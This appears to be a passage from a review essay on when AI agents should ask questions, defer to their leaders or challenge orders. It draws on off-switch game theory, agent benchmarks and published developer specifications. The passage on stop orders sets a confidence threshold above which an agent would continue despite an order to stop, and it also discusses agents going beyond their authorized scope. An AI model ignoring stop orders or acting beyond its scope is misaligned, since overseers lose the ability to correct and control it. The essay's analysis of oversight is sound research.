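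Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that a robot has less reason to defer to a person if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to longer tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking.

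These calculations rely on the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, which may itself be wrong. Consider an agent that is 95% sure of its plans but right about only 70% of them, with a leader who misjudges 10% of them. The agent will act without asking because it thinks she is twice as likely to be wrong as it is. If a good plan gains 10 points and a bad one loses 10, acting yields 4 points on average, while asking would yield 6.

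The wording of the question also matters. The leader in the aircraft-manufacturer example will say yes if an agent asks whether to use $71.2 billion, but she has a reason to look again if it tells her that the filing gives $63.1 billion and asks which figure to use.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

*Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent estimate how much better its decision would be with an answer, then subtract the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or goes ahead if no question is worth its cost. For an order that may be wrong, a simple version is to ask when

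*p* × *r* × *W* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the order is wrong, *r* is the chance that the question would make the leader notice, *W* is the cost of the wrong work, and *c* is the cost of the question. If a question takes 4 minutes of her time, including the time she needs to get back to what she was doing, the agent should ask when the chance of error is above these levels:

| Time she would need to repair the work | If she always notices the error | If she notices half the time |
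|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 eight-hour days | 0.4% | 0.8% |

An agent about to rename a file should probably do so without asking, but an orchestrator about to pass an order to 50 agents should ask the leader about even a slight doubt, because one answer can protect all their work. If the 50 agents each asked instead, answering them would take the leader more than three hours.

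Because the leader's attention is limited, an agent should also check whether it can find the answer itself before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that rely on the same person for help. An agent that searches for missing information leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, and an agent that does ask can keep working while it waits. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how often an agent may interrupt and scores it on its task reward minus a penalty for using the user's attention. The penalty is larger for questions whose answers seem unlikely to help.

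Timing affects both sides of the inequality. If an agent asks when half the work is done, the answer can prevent only the other half from going wrong. By then, though, the agent may have seen evidence that lets it ask a much better question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) also cites research on people showing that the timing of an interruption affects task outcomes.

### Questions between agents

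An agent can put some of its questions to another agent instead of the leader. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask about it, which agent to ask, and what to say. They first had annotators classify the errors in 824 execution logs:

| Type of handoff error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | An agent passes on a wrong figure as fact | 36.8% |
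| Data gap | A message leaves out a unit or a condition | 29.1% |
| Referential drift | Two agents use one name for different things | 27.3% |
| Capability gap | An agent gets a task it isn't suited to | 6.8% |

AgentAsk learned from examples of a stronger model's questions, then from trial and error, with a penalty for repeated questions. Lin and colleagues added it to four multi-agent systems without changing how they organized their work. Average accuracy on five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, accuracy rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points.

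In one system that solved mathematics word problems, AgentAsk's smaller model raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.9%, while adding 8% to the running time and 5% to the cost. GPT-5 raised accuracy to 95.1% but added 29% to the running time and 34% to the cost. Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. On programming tasks, removing the penalty for repeated questions lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 81.3% and made the system slower.

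In AgentAsk, one question resolved 82.5% of data gaps, 75.4% of signal corruption, 58.3% of referential drift and 49.5% of capability gaps. But AgentAsk questions only other agents, and the benchmark tasks themselves were sound. It can recover a spending limit that the planning agent left out of its message, but if the leader never gave a limit, the planning agent has none to report and might invent one.

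### Do agents ask when they should?

Agents that decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026). Its method looks for a wide range of possible questions, then keeps only the ones that matter. This approach had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding useless ones for all four coding agents tested on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), where a model must either write code or ask one question at each turn. Some tests may overstate how readily agents ask questions in ordinary use. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, instructs agents to ask when a request is ambiguous.

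An agent gains little by asking a person who doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

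In one example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments did go through and only the confirmation got lost. An agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice. The user hasn't read the logs, so asking her what she wants probably wouldn't uncover the problem.

Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks like this, each with five requirements that an agent could discover. The user's first instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with this instruction than with a full one. A simulated user then described visible problems, such as a double charge, and let the agents make up to four attempts in all, but this didn't close the gap. In most failures, the agents never opened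 the relevant record, ignored evidence they had already produced, or fixed the reported case without finding the general rule. Because the researchers designed every task to have hidden requirements, these losses don't show how often ordinary orders fail. Telling agents to treat the instruction as evidence improved their scores by 16 to 34 points over literal obedience.

A user can also give the right goal but suggest the wrong way to reach it, like a driver who asks for a louder stereo because the engine is rattling. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, added plausible but wrong suggestions to six existing benchmarks and left the tasks themselves unchanged. The table shows the scores of the five models on two of them, before and after:

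| Model | Customer service | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 67.9 → 61.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 76.5 → 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 → 67.2 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 → 65.8 | 67.4 → 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 → 53.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 |

In the customer-service test, Wu and colleagues told the simulated user to accept the agent's advice if it pushed back, so an objection could have been enough to get the task back on course. Scores fell further when the user demanded a detailed explanation before accepting, so an agent has to explain the mistake as well as notice it. The comparison between companies' models is less certain because, on the command-line tasks, each Gemini model wrote its own misleading suggestions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them for the other two. A general instruction to watch for bad suggestions helped only partly.

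Agents can also follow a mistaken correction. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) finds that agents damage work they finished correctly when a later message wrongly calls it faulty. A leader who misreads a good report could cause an error this way even though her original order was right.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how they want their models to handle doubtful instructions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an instruction that seems to be a mistake, such as one with a missing "not", doesn't automatically apply. The model should lean towards asking the user before it does anything with serious consequences. It may politely object to a request that goes against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision. It should also avoid trivial questions, because people who have to confirm everything get into the habit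 of saying yes.

OpenAI wants agents to work within an agreed scope that sets out what they may do, what they may spend and when they must pause. They need approval to go beyond it, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. An agent that delegates work must make sure its subagents keep to the same scope and obey any order to stop. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added the scope rules in September 2025 and in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command rather than independently pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity.

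Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives Claude more room for ethical judgment, within limits. Claude must never do certain things, such as give significant help with a biological attack, even if it becomes convinced that ethics requires them. It should also not undermine legitimate human oversight, for example by resisting an instruction to stop, even when it is confident that it is right. Askell and Carlsmith, its main authors, write that this "does not mean blind obedience, including towards Anthropic". Claude can refuse to help with something it considers wrong, as long as it refuses openly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage under which Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and not do deliberately poor work while implying that it is doing its best.

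These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the *Model Spec* yet, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### How much should an agent defer?

The main argument for strict deference is that nobody can yet reliably tell when an agent's judgment is better than its leader's. Askell and Carlsmith point out that imperfect training could unintentionally give a model mistaken views or harmful values. Such a model might be just as confident as a sound one, so its confidence is no reason to let it overrule people. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but conclude that robots should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

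The argument for challenging orders is that people can't correct mistakes they don't know about. The user who asked for payment retries didn't know about the double charges, and an agent that followed her wording exactly would have left her to find out from angry customers. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that today's agents are too quick to accept bad suggestions, so a little more resistance would probably help.

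The two sides are closer than they seem, because an agent can challenge an order without overriding it. Both would want the checkout agent to tell the user about the double charges. It could also make sure the new module charges each order only once, since that is plainly part of making checkout work. If it found customers had already paid twice, it should ask the user before refunding them, because she never authorized it to spend money. The harder cases fall between that fix and the refunds, where an agent has to judge whether a change is part of the job.

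An order to stop deserves more deference than most. If obeying a mistaken stop wastes an hour and ignoring a correct one wastes 100 hours, an agent should continue only if it is more than 99% sure that the order is mistaken. Few agents have proved reliable enough to justify that much confidence, and an agent that disagrees can still object after it stops.

An objection from deep in a chain also has to reach the leader. If objections must pass back through five agents and each agent forwards 90% of them, she will hear only 59%. Agents that can write to her directly avoid this loss, though with 50 of them she will probably need an orchestrator to combine duplicate questions.
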